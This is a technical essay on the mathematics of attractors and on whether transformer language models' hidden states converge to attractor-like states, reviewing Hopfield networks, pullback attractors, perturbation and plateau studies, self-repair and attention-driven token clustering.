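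The second is attraction from a neighbourhood. Every trajectory that starts close enough to A must approach it and stay close on the way. The notes show why staying close matters with the rule τ → τ + sin²(πτ)/10 on a circle, where τ = 1 is the same point as τ = 0. Every trajectory approaches 0, but one that starts just past 0 first travels all the way round. A small push can therefore send the state far from 0, and most authors don't count such a point as an attractor.

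The third requirement is that the set be indecomposable, which MathWorld's *Attractor* explains as meaning that it cannot be split into two or more attractors with distinct basins. For example, under the map x → x²(3 − 2x), the interval from 0 to 1 is invariant and attracts nearby points. But all trajectories that start in the interval below ½ go to 0, and all those that start above ½ go to 1, so the interval fails this requirement and the attractors are its two endpoints.

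The basin of attraction of A is the set of starting states whose trajectories approach A. In the last example, the two basins meet at ½, a fixed point that repels nearby states.

The family x → x² − c has several types of attractor. At c = 0, the point 0 attracts every starting point between −1 and 1. At c = 1, the attractor is a cycle that alternates between 0 and −1, and a trajectory from 0.5 approaches it through −0.75, −0.44, −0.81, −0.35 and so on. At c ≈ 1.4012, almost every trajectory approaches a Cantor set, an infinitely fragmented set of points that contains no cycle. Attractors with such fractal structure are called strange. On many of them the motion is also chaotic, so neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially while staying near the attractor. Edward Lorenz worked out an example in 1963, and interest grew after David Ruelle and Floris Takens suggested in 1971 that strange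 attractors might cause turbulence.

The Cantor set at c ≈ 1.4012 fails the neighbourhood requirement because exceptional starts that never approach it lie arbitrarily close to every state. Milnor therefore proposed a looser definition, which requires that a randomly chosen start have a positive probability of approaching the set and that no smaller set attract essentially the same starts. This definition is closer to what an experiment with random starting states can test.

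### What is not an attractor

Researchers often find that related prompts have similar hidden states at some layer. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, average the states of such prompts and call the average an attractor. An average at one layer locates a cluster but doesn't show that displaced states return to it. For example, the rule x → x + 1 keeps a cluster of points together forever, but the points never converge to a limit.

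A frequent output isn't necessarily an attractor. A loaded die may land on six half the time, but each throw is independent of the last, so no process brings it back to six.

A trajectory stays near a metastable state for a long time and then leaves. The rule x → x + x² + 0.0001 has no fixed point, since it increases every x. Near 0 the increase is so small that a trajectory takes almost 300 steps to get from −0.1 to 0.1. Someone who saw only 30 steps from the middle of that stretch would probably conclude that the trajectory had reached a fixed point.

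Contraction, the shrinking of distances between trajectories, is the easiest of these to mistake for an attractor because it does produce one when the rule is constant. It guarantees much less when the rule changes from step to step. "Attractor-like" is the best term for behaviour that has some property of an attractor, such as clustering or shrinking distances, but doesn't meet the definition.

### Pullback attractors: a target that moves

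The definition of an attractor A requires invariance under a single map, f(A) = A, but each block of a transformer has its own weights and so applies a different map. Trajectories can still converge toward each other without a shared fixed point. For example, they do so under the rule x → 0.5x + c with a new c at every layer, even though the fixed point, 2c, changes from layer to layer.

The theory of non-autonomous systems deals with this by fixing the layer of arrival and moving the start further and further back. Let c(n) be the number that layer n adds. A trajectory that started k layers earlier at x₀ arrives at layer n with the value

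x(n) = x₀/2^k + c(n−1) + c(n−2)/2 + c(n−3)/4 + … + c(n−k)/2^(k−1)

As k grows, the first term vanishes. If the added numbers stay bounded, the rest converges to a value a(n) that doesn't depend on x₀. For example, if the last three numbers are 1, 4 and −2, they contribute −2 + 2 + 0.25 = 0.25 to a(n). If no number exceeds 4 in absolute value, all the earlier ones together change a(n) by at most 1. The values a(n) form a trajectory with one location per layer, and this moving point is the pullback attractor.

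Huynh and Kalkan (2022), in *Pullback and forward attractors of contractive difference equations*, prove a general version. Single steps may increase the distances between states, as long as the states stay bounded and every run of some fixed number of steps shrinks those distances by at least a fixed factor. Exactly one bounded trajectory then has both an infinite past and an infinite future. It attracts in the pullback sense and also in the forward sense, in which other trajectories approach it as time goes on.

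Without contraction, pullback and forward attraction are independent, as *A Lyapunov function for pullback attractors* points out. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) give an example in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, using the rule x → tanh(u·x/(1 + |x|)), where u is 1/1.5 before time 0 and 1.5 from then on. The only trajectory with an infinite past is x = 0, so it is the pullback attractor. But from time 0 onwards it repels, and every other trajectory goes to about 0.41 or −0.41. *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) calls this lack of forward attraction a key drawback of the theory.

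Ceni and colleagues therefore count a trajectory as an attractor only if it attracts its neighbours at a uniform rate at all times. A driven recurrent network can have several such attractors, and its starting state determines which one it follows. They prove that a stable fixed point becomes such an attractor if the inputs vary only slightly. Their definition gives an exact meaning to the claim that a system whose rule changes over time has several basins.

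All these definitions still rely on infinite time, but a forward pass has only finitely many steps. Girod and Hüls, in *On areas of attraction and repulsion in finite time dynamical systems*, note that short time intervals call for finite-time concepts. On such an interval an attracting trajectory is not unique, so Giesl and Rasmussen, in *Areas of attraction for nonautonomous differential equations on finite time intervals*, study areas of attraction instead. Under the halving rule, for example, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by the same factor of 4,096 over twelve layers, so no one trajectory can be identified as the attractor. Researchers can still measure how strongly a finite stack shrinks a given region of states and where it sends that region, but they cannot identify a single state where the region would settle.

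### Hopfield's network

The network that John Hopfield described in 1982 applies the same rule at every step and can run for as long as needed. It has N units, each with the value +1 or −1. To store P patterns ξ¹, …, ξᴾ, each a list of N such values, one sets the weight between units i and j to

w_ij = Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ, with w_ii = 0

Two units that agree in most patterns get a positive weight, and two that usually differ get a negative one. The energy of a state s is

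E(s) = −½ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij s_i s_j

An update picks one unit i, computes its input h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j, and sets s_i to the sign of h_i. If h_i is zero, the unit keeps its value.

No update can raise the energy. Since w_ij = w_ji, the terms of E that contain s_i add up to −s_i h_i, and h_i does not depend on s_i because w_ii = 0. If unit i flips, s_i changes to match the sign of h_i, so this part of the energy goes from |h_i| to −|h_i| and the total falls by 2|h_i|. There are only 2^N states, so if every unit keeps being updated, the network must reach a state that no update changes.

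Take eight units and two patterns:

A = (+ + + + − − − −)
B = (+ − + − + − + −)

Suppose the network starts from A with its first unit flipped, s = (− + + + − − − −). The definition of the weights gives h_i = A_i (A·s) + B_i (B·s) − 2s_i. Since A·s = 6 and B·s = −2, the input to the first unit is 6 − 2 + 2 = 6. This is positive, so the unit flips back. The energy falls from −12 to −24, a drop of twice the input, consistent with the argument. The inputs to the other seven units have the same signs as their values, so those units don't change.

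The network returns to A whichever single unit of A we flip, so A attracts all eight of its nearest neighbours. The state (− + − + − − − −) is at the edge of A's basin, two flips from both A and −B, the negative of B. If unit 1 updates first, the network ends in A, and if unit 6 updates first, it ends in −B. −B is an attractor even though it was never stored, because reversing every sign leaves the energy unchanged.

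The proof depends on symmetric weights. Suppose unit 1 copies unit 2, while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1. If they update in turn, they cycle through all four possible states, so no energy function can exist for them.

Stored patterns also interfere with one another. In a network of N units storing P patterns, the pattern being recalled contributes about N to each unit's input, and the others add a random sum of about √(PN). Recall therefore fails once P is a sizeable fraction of N. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) gives the limit as about 0.138N random patterns if small errors are tolerated, or about nine patterns for 64 units.

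### From the energy function to attention

Up to a constant, the classical energy is minus half the sum of the squared overlaps ξ^μ·s. Replacing the square with a steeper function gives the best match more weight. Suppose a state has an overlap of 60 with one pattern and 10 with each of 40 others. The squares are 3,600 for the best match and 4,000 for the others combined, while the cubes are 216,000 and 40,000. The storage capacity grows in proportion to d^(n−1) with n-th powers, where d is the number of units, and reaches 2^(d/2) with an exponential.

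Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version to vectors of real numbers. For stored patterns x_1, …, x_N, which form the columns of a matrix X, and a state ξ, their energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i·ξ) + ½|ξ|² + constant

For large β, the first term is close to minus the largest overlap. The second keeps the state from growing without limit. The gradient of E is ξ − Xp, where p = softmax(βXᵀξ). Setting the gradient to zero gives the condition for a fixed point, and also the update rule:

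ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

This step lowers the energy unless ξ is already a fixed point. The first term of E is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent at the current ξ. Replacing that term with its tangent gives an upper bound on E that equals E at ξ and has its minimum at Xp. Moving from ξ to Xp lowers the bound by ½|Xp − ξ|², so E falls by at least that much.

In a one-dimensional example with stored patterns 1 and −1, the update rule reduces to ξ → tanh(βξ). At β = 4, a trajectory starting at 0.5 moves to 0.964 and then to 0.999, so the first step covers 93% of the distance to the fixed point. If β is 1 or less, every trajectory converges to 0, the average of the two patterns. For the general case, Ramsauer and colleagues find three kinds of fixed point: those close to a single pattern, to the average of a group of similar patterns, and to the average of all patterns. They call the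 second kind "metastable states", although these are true fixed points, which a trajectory never leaves.

Attention can be derived from the Hopfield update by taking the tokens' keys K as the stored patterns, a query as the state, and 1/√d_k as β, where d_k is the dimension of a key. For a matrix Q of queries, the update is then softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)K. Multiplying this by a matrix W_V gives the attention formula, with KW_V as the values.

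Ramsauer and colleagues also prove that one step is enough to retrieve a pattern with small error if the patterns are well separated. The separation of a pattern is its overlap with itself minus its largest overlap with any other pattern, and the retrieval error falls exponentially with β times the separation. For a query that equals one of 1,000 stored patterns, their bound guarantees an error below 1% of the largest pattern norm once β times the separation reaches about 12.

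They also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension. For small vectors, the proof guarantees only a few patterns. In their two worked examples, with a failure probability of 0.1%, it guarantees about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 11 in 75. Retrieval is never exact, because softmax gives every pattern some weight. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) replaces softmax with functions that can give a weight of exactly zero, which makes exact retrieval possible and keeps the exponential capacity.

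### How far the match goes in a trained transformer

*Self-Attention Based Semantic Decomposition in Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) describes the Hopfield update as equivalent to self-attention "with some minor adjustments". This is fair for a single lookup, since an attention head compares a query with stored keys and returns a blend weighted towards the best matches. Such lookups may well be part of how models recall facts. The adjustments matter much more for convergence than for a single lookup.

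In a transformer, a separate matrix produces the values from the hidden states. The theorem requires the values to be a function of the keys, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) also includes this condition when it restates the result. Even values that meet this condition can prevent convergence, because the energy argument covers only updates that return a blend of the keys themselves. In the one-dimensional example, let each value be the negative of its key, so the keys 1 and −1 have the values −1 and 1. The attention weights are the same as before, but the rule becomes ξ → −tanh(4ξ), which has no counterpart to the energy that guaranteed convergence. Starting from 0.5, it gives −0.964, 0.999, −0.999 and so on, alternating in sign forever.

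A transformer also adds the head's output to the hidden state, whereas the Hopfield update replaces the state. With the original values, the example becomes ξ → ξ + tanh(4ξ), and the state goes from 0.5 to 1.46, 2.46 and 3.46 and never settles. Layer normalization keeps the input to the next block within bounds, but it changes the update rule again, and the new rule would need its own energy function. The other heads and an MLP also change the state before the next layer applies new keys to it, so each attention layer is at best one step on an energy function that the next layer replaces.

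Plain gradient descent on a single energy for the whole text also can't produce causal attention. If all tokens moved down the gradient of a shared energy, token 5's effect on token 9's update would have to equal token 9's effect on token 5's update, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. A causal mask lets token 5 affect token 9 but blocks the reverse effect.

Ramsauer and colleagues examined several trained versions of BERT, an older transformer without a causal mask, and counted how many tokens were needed to make up 90% of each head's attention weight. Many heads in the lower layers spread their attention over more than half the text, while many in the middle layers concentrated on a few tokens. They interpreted these as heads near different kinds of fixed point. But the count describes the weights in a single step. To show that a query is near a fixed point, one would have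 to repeat the update and check whether the query stays there.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) compares language models with Hopfield networks more directly. It studies a loop in which the model's next input is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, while the prompt stays fixed. Without the network, leaving only the embeddings and the softmax, the loop is exactly a modern Hopfield update, so it lowers an energy at every step and can't cycle. With the full transformer, the loop still contains the Hopfield update but is no longer guaranteed to converge. It can cycle or become chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a vector added to the residual stream.

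### Transformers built around an energy function

Some researchers start from an energy and derive the network from it. The Energy Transformer, which Benjamin Hoover and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a single block repeatedly, and each pass moves the tokens down the gradient of an energy function. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Dynamics Attractor Transformer*, extended this design in June 2026. Their energy has an attention term, which contains queries and keys but no separate values, and a Hopfield term with learned patterns. The state x of a token follows

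τ dx/dt = −x + Wx − ωx − ∇E

where τ sets the time scale, ω is a learned damping strength, and W is a learned matrix that couples the entries of x. The gradient is with respect to the layer-normalized state.

Because of the extra terms, E itself need not fall. Zhang and colleagues prove that if W is symmetric, the sum of E and an integral along the state's path so far never increases. This is weaker than an ordinary energy argument. An energy depends only on the present state, so a system that keeps lowering it can never return to an earlier state. The sum also depends on the path, so it could keep falling while the state goes round in a loop, and the theorem alone doesn't exclude cycles. The theorem also applies to continuous time, while the actual model takes finite steps.

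The model had the best accuracy on five of seven graph-classification benchmarks, in which the task is to classify whole networks of linked nodes. Removing W lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 83.1% on one benchmark, DD, and from 93.5% to 82.8% on another, NCI1. An unrestricted W, which breaks the symmetry condition, scored 98.0% and 82.9%. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their symmetric, low-rank design. However, a symmetric W with twice the default rank did even worse on NCI1, at 77.0%, so rank seems to matter there at least as much as symmetry. The repeated updates also make the model slower. It took 6.5 milliseconds to process a batch, compared with 1.5 for an ordinary graph transformer of about the same size.

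These models show that attention can be part of a system with an energy-like guarantee if the designer builds in the conditions. The guarantee doesn't carry over to ordinary language models, because they have separate values, a causal mask and different weights in every block, and nothing in their design makes the influence between tokens symmetric. Zhang and colleagues tested their design only on graphs, with about a million parameters, so it is not known how much the same restrictions would reduce a language model's performance.

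## Whether the layers pull hidden states back

An attractor brings displaced states back. The direct way to look for one in a forward pass is to change a hidden state partway through the network, let the remaining layers run, and measure whether the changed state gets closer to the path it would otherwise have followed.

The gap between a displaced hidden state and the original can shrink relative to their length without any correction, because hidden states usually get longer with depth. Suppose a displaced state is 1 unit away from an original of length 10, and every later layer adds the same vector to both. If the original's length grows to 100, the displacement falls from 10% of that length to 1%, although no layer has responded to it. This dilution affects the model's computation, since each block operates on a normalized copy of its input, but it would happen to any displacement in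 a growing sum. Correction requires updates that depend on the displacement and oppose it.

### Correlations and rotations in Llama 3.1

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) used methods from neuroscience to study Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They recorded the last token's state before attention and again before the MLP in every layer, which gave 64 successive states for each of 1,000 short passages. They treated each coordinate as a "unit", like a neuron in a brain recording.

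Across passages, the correlation between a unit's values at consecutive recording points exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose with depth. The residual connection makes this continuity hard to avoid, although Fernando and Guitchounts call it unexpected. Even in a random walk that starts at zero and takes independent steps of equal size, the correlation between the positions after n and n + 1 steps is √(n/(n+1)), which is 0.82 for n = 2 and 0.99 for n = 63.

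For each unit, they plotted its value on the horizontal axis and the value's gradient, the rate at which it changes from layer to layer, on the vertical axis. The curve through the 64 points looped round 10.74 times on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They liken the loops to unstable periodic orbits, closed trajectories that nearby trajectories move away from.

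However, plotting any fluctuating value against its own gradient will produce clockwise loops, whether the fluctuations come from an oscillator or from chance. Above the horizontal axis the gradient is positive, so the value is increasing and the point moves right, while below the axis the value is decreasing and the point moves left. The point therefore completes a loop each time the value rises to a peak and falls to a trough.

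Chance alone also gives about the right number of loops. Take a random walk with independent, normally distributed steps s(1), s(2) and so on, and estimate the gradient at each point as the average of the steps before and after it. The curve then moves from one point to the next by the vector

(s(n), (s(n+1) − s(n−1))/2)

Fernando and Guitchounts count rotations by adding up the changes in this vector's direction. Stretching the vertical axis by a factor of √2 leaves the average count the same, and makes each vector equal to the previous one turned clockwise by 90 degrees and shrunk by a factor of √2, plus independent noise. The average turn would be 90 degrees, but the noise sometimes pushes a turn past 180 degrees, and their method counts it as a smaller turn the other way. This lowers the average to 64 degrees, or 0.177 of a rotation. A curve with 64 points has 62 turns, so a random walk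 makes about 11 rotations.

The shuffle control does not exclude this explanation. If one shuffles the values and recomputes the gradients, points above the axis still tend to move right, so the curve still circulates. A count near zero suggests that each value kept its old gradient when it was shuffled, which breaks the link between a point's height and its direction of travel. The control therefore shows that the plot depends on this link, which every series has. A random walk is the better control, as it is for smooth-looking paths. The loops are also not orbits of a two-variable system, because one coordinate and its gradient do not determine the next value.

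### Moving a state to a new place

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested for recovery directly. They computed the two directions along which the states from all layers varied most and laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over that plane. They replaced the hidden state at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with the state corresponding to each grid point, and followed the moved states for up to 12 recording points. The baseline was a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

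States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 ended closer to the undisturbed path, and varied less, than states moved at layers 0 and 31. The result for layer 31 means little, because almost no layers remain after it to bring a state back. The results for the middle layers are more interesting, but the experiment measured recovery only within the plane. Moving a state to a grid point sets two coordinates and replaces everything else with the average, which erases nearly all the information about the prompt. The plane also mostly reflects how states change with depth, and Sarfati and colleagues found that even random tokens follow much the same path through the layers of GPT-2. A moved state could therefore rejoin this common path without recovering what the model had computed about the prompt.

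The two published accounts of the experiment also disagree. In a later conference abstract with the same title, Fernando and Guitchounts report a pull towards the original states at layers 0 and 7, and systematic movement at later layers that did not lead back to those states. They no longer mention the rotations. Layer 7 is the only layer where both accounts report a return, and one prompt is too few to show how general that is.

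### Stable regions and activation plateaus

A larger group of studies measures how far a hidden state can be pushed before the output changes. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's state early in GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping its length constant. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Artificial states drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau. Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, warned that the explanation might be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on states unlike those it normally produces.

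Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between real hidden states. They ran two prompts, A and B, recorded the last token's state after the first layer for each, and mixed the two states in 50 proportions. They put each mixture back into the run on prompt A and measured how far the state after the last layer was from its original value. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very", the final state hardly moved at first as B's share increased, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For a pair that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the final state changed at a nearly even rate throughout.

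They repeated this for 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using two OLMo models and three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models changed almost evenly. They concluded that the residual stream divides into stable regions, within which small changes have little effect. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although later researchers found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

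The output can be insensitive to a change in the hidden state even when the layers do not pull the state back. Suppose a state has two coordinates, every layer copies both unchanged, and the logits depend only on the first. A change to the second coordinate remains in full after the last layer but never affects the output.

Janiak and colleagues avoid this extreme case by comparing hidden states rather than probabilities, but they divide the distance by the distance between the two endpoints. This fraction can fall without any contraction. For example, two original states might be 10 units apart, with a mixture 2 units from the first. If the layers move the originals to 100 units apart and the mixture to 4 units from the first, its relative distance falls from 0.2 to 0.04. The curve then has a plateau, even though the mixture is twice as far from the first original as before. A plateau shows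 that the layers stretch the space between two states unevenly, with most of the stretching at the boundary. Absolute distances are needed to tell whether the layers also shrink the space on either side.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the stretching to the MLPs in GPT-2 Large. They recorded the states at every later layer and found that each one flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary a little more. They then held the output of either the attention parts or the MLPs at its average over all mixtures. Freezing attention had little effect, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. The MLPs' sensitivity to their input also spiked at the boundary. A version of the model without layer normalization gave almost the same curves.

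Two basins of attraction would produce this gradual sharpening. Under the map x → x²(3 − 2x), which has attractors at 0 and 1, a state that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10. But because Shinkle and Heimersheim also measured relative distance, their curves are equally consistent with layers that only push the two sides apart.

### Why a plateau might exist

One explanation of the plateaus is that the network corrects its own noise. Many researchers think language models store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as nearly perpendicular directions. Each active feature then leaks slightly into the others, so the network would need to suppress small leaks while letting strong signals through.

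Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. If the network detects individual features, a push along one feature's direction should end the plateau sooner than an equally strong push split between two features. They computed directions for features such as gender or wealth from the average difference between matched prompts, rotated states at layer 2 towards them, and measured the resulting distance at the second-to-last layer. They summarized each pair of directions by an exponent p, which is 2 if only the overall size of the push matters and higher if a push along one direction has more effect than an equally strong push split between both.

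The median exponent was 2.30 for pairs of these concept directions and 2.02 for random directions. Exponents were also above 2 in the other five models tested. The difference is small. An even mixture of two directions to which the model is equally sensitive has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a single direction, or about 5% further at p = 2.30. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's own features. In a small network with known features, they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4, which fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from those features.

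They also name rival explanations for the plateaus. Training may have made the model robust, perhaps through broad basins of attraction, or the layers may bring states back to a curved surface on which real states lie. If the layers correct noise, a displaced state should return to its original value, whereas if they bring states back to a surface, it need only reach some point on that surface, which may belong to a different text.

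### Real states and imitations

Several researchers have looked for signs of correction by feeding artificial states into a model. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built such states by adding up features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. These states had no plateaus like those around real ones, so adding up plausible features is not enough to produce them.

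*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compared real and artificial hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The researchers drew a circle of equal-length vectors through a hidden state, passed every point on it through one or more layers, and measured how fast the output moved per degree. The speed was lowest near real states and peaked about 90 degrees away. When a circle passed through two real states, each lay in its own low-speed stretch, with a barrier of higher speed between them. Two artificial states generated to match the mean and covariance of real ones usually shared one stretch. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

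Finlayson and colleagues call the low-speed stretches attracting basins, but their measurements only show where the layers stretch the space least. If the layers double distances in one place and multiply them by ten in another, the first place has the lower speed, but it isn't an attracting basin because nearby states still move apart there.

Finlayson and colleagues' best evidence of correction is how the states' lengths changed. Real states grew moderately at each layer, while many artificial states got shorter. In 4,096 dimensions, an update unrelated to the state would be nearly perpendicular to it and make it slightly longer. A layer can shorten a state only by adding an update that points partly against it, so these layers were removing part of what they had received. In Llama, the artificial states' growth then approached that of real states over the following layers, which Finlayson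 and colleagues interpret as a drift into more natural regions.

This is closer to a return than a plateau, but the evidence is incomplete. An artificial state has no undisturbed path to go back to, so the experiment can only show that it comes to resemble real states in general. The resemblance is in growth rate, which states in many different parts of the space could share. Dilution probably also contributes, since each layer adds its output and the artificial starting vector becomes a smaller share of the sum. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except the marker at the start of the text, which isolates the MLPs but also removes what attention would normally add. They report that growth patterns were similar with the context left in.

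### Self-repair

When researchers switch off one part of a language model, later parts often compensate, so the damage is smaller than expected. This is called self-repair. Thomas McGrath and colleagues described it in 2023 as the "Hydra effect", and Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied it further in 2024.

Self-repair is another case in which the output can recover even if the hidden state does not. If a later attention head writes the missing answer into the residual stream along a different direction, the model predicts the same token from a different hidden state. Redundancy is enough to explain the recovery.

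Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related effect in undamaged models. They compared different layers' updates on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers' updates tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, if two updates have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not show this opposition. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. In OLMo 7B, it was absent when training was 5% complete but had begun to appear by 21%.

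To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's update before the second layer received it. When they doubled the update, the second layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the cosine similarity often became positive, especially in early layers, so the second layer added part of what was missing. The response changed almost linearly with the scale of the update. The second layer's update therefore depends on the displacement and opposes it, which is the condition for correction.

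The correction is selective, however. Patrawala and colleagues examined the directions that made up most of the first layer's update and found that the second layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half, so a displacement along one of the strengthened directions grows. They propose that one layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next removes those that do not fit the context, but they have not tested this. They also warn that removing a whole update puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the compensation may have a separate cause.

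This mechanism also cannot explain plateaus in general, because Heimersheim and Mendel first observed them in GPT-2, one of the two families in which neighbouring updates do not oppose each other. Models seem to have more than one way of limiting the effect of a disturbance.

### Concept Attractors and iterated function systems

Chytas and Singh make the strongest claim about attractors across layers. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds and found that the hidden states at layer 24 formed a separate cluster for each world. Other themes clustered best at other layers, such as layer 19 for programming languages and layer 18 for literature. They propose that the clusters form because the layers act as an iterated function system.

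An iterated function system is a finite collection of maps, each of which shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor. One step applies every map to a set of points and combines the results. For example, the maps x → x/3 and x → x/3 + 2/3 turn the interval from 0 to 1 into two intervals of length 1/3, then four of length 1/9, and in the limit a Cantor set. John Hutchinson proved in 1981 that such a system always has exactly one attractor and converges to it from any bounded starting set.

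Chytas and Singh mostly use one map per concept, φ(v) = Mv + t, where M is a matrix that shrinks distances and t is a constant vector. They fit M, t and the number of repetitions k so that applying φ k times to the prompts' states at layer 0 gives vectors as close as possible to the states at the clustering layer. Applying φ forever would bring every vector to the fixed point (I − M)⁻¹t, where I is the identity matrix. They expect the cluster to lie near this point.

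A good fit is weak evidence because the map is very flexible. For states of 4,096 numbers, M has almost 17 million entries. A single application of some φ can send any seven starting vectors in general position exactly to any seven targets, and this φ can be a contraction as long as the differences between the vectors shrink. A good fit then shows only that the prompts' states came closer together, which was already observed. A stronger test, which Chytas and Singh do not report, would be to fit the map on some prompts and predict the states of others at several intermediate layers.

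A network also doesn't need an attractor to bring related prompts together. Any network that computes a category must give its members something in common. For example, a rule that outputs 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones sends all positive numbers to the same point in a single step. In a language model, the words "Gandalf" and "Mount Doom" both make talk of Tolkien more likely, so their states very likely share a component for that theme.

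Chytas and Singh pick the layer at which the distance between clusters most exceeds the spread within them. By this measure, the clusters must be less distinct at every later layer, which for literature means the 13 layers after layer 18. This suggests that the states gather only temporarily, whereas states approaching an attractor would stay close to it through the later layers.

Complete contraction would also remove the differences between prompts. If each of 24 layers shrank the distances between prompts by 20%, less than 0.5% of the original distances would remain, and at the fixed point none would. The model would then have to give the same answer to every question about Tolkien. Since it gives different answers, the differences must survive in some directions, at a size that later layers can use. A single contraction also has only one fixed point, so prompts about Harry Potter and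 Star Wars would end up in the same place. Chytas and Singh therefore fit a separate map for each concept, but the network applies the same layers to every prompt. Choosing the right map requires recognizing the concept, which is the computation the maps were supposed to explain.

Chytas and Singh's practical results do not depend on attractors. They averaged the states of toxic sentences at layer 16 and subtracted this average from each token's state while a Llama 2 model rewrote toxic posts. The toxicity score fell from 71.6 to 37.7, so the average carries information that the model uses. But a pull towards the average in later layers would have counteracted the subtraction, unless the subtraction was large enough to move the state into another basin of attraction.

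One of their experiments shows that an average over all examples can work less well than an average over similar ones. They gave the model a number and added an average state taken from examples of subtracting 1. For three-digit numbers, the average of all the examples produced the right answer 58% of the time, while the average of the three-digit examples did so 84% of the time. The examples form separate clusters by number of digits, and the overall average may fall in the gap between them, where the model's states are rare.

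## Tokens that cluster as they pass through attention

The perturbation experiments mostly followed one hidden state at a time. But attention makes each token's update depend on other tokens, so a text's hidden states evolve together. Mathematicians have proved that, in a simplified model of this process, attention can make all of a text's tokens converge to a single point. These clusters consist of tokens within one text, unlike the clusters of prompts that share a theme.

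### Particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the n tokens of a text as particles x_1, …, x_n on the unit sphere. They read depth as continuous time, and each token moves according to

dx_i/dt = P_i (Σ_j A_ij x_j), with A_ij = exp(β x_i·x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i·x_k)

The A_ij are softmax attention weights, so the sum is an average of all tokens in which tokens similar to x_i count for more. The number β sets how much more, from equal weights at β = 0 to large β, where a token attends almost only to itself and its closest neighbours. P_i removes the part of the average that points along x_i, which keeps the token on the sphere and stands in for layer normalization.

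The simplified model has one attention head, no MLP and no causal mask, and its query, key and value matrices are all the identity. Since these matrices are the same at every depth, the system is autonomous, and it makes sense to study its long-run behavior.

In three or more dimensions, for every β ≥ 0 and almost every starting arrangement, all tokens converge to one common point, which depends on where they started. The proof uses an energy, the sum of exp(β x_i·x_j) over all pairs, which never decreases as the tokens move and is largest when they all coincide. Every trajectory converges to an arrangement where the energy has zero slope. All such arrangements except the full cluster are saddles, where moving in some direction increases the energy, and only a negligible set of starting arrangements leads to one. The two-dimensional case stayed open for longer, but *The Mean-Field Dynamics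 of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reports a recent proof that covers it.

Convergence is exponentially fast if all tokens start in the same hemisphere. The probability that n random points in d dimensions share a hemisphere equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 coin tosses. For a full context in GPT-2 small, that means at most 767 heads in 1,023 tosses, which is practically certain. However, the guaranteed rate falls exponentially with β, so convergence can still be very slow when β is large.

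The result also depends on the value matrix. If this matrix is minus the identity, tokens repel each other and the energy falls. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, which Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues also published in 2023, shows that, for fixed weights, the shape the tokens approach depends on the matrix's eigenvalues.

### Rank collapse

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had already found a more drastic version of clustering. They studied pure attention networks, which have no MLPs and in which each layer's attention output replaces the hidden states instead of being added to them. Let r be the distance from the hidden states to the nearest arrangement in which all tokens are identical. They prove that one layer reduces r to at most C·r³, where C depends on the size of the weights. With C = 1, a distance of 0.1 falls to at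 most 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. The exponent triples at every layer, so the decline is doubly exponential.

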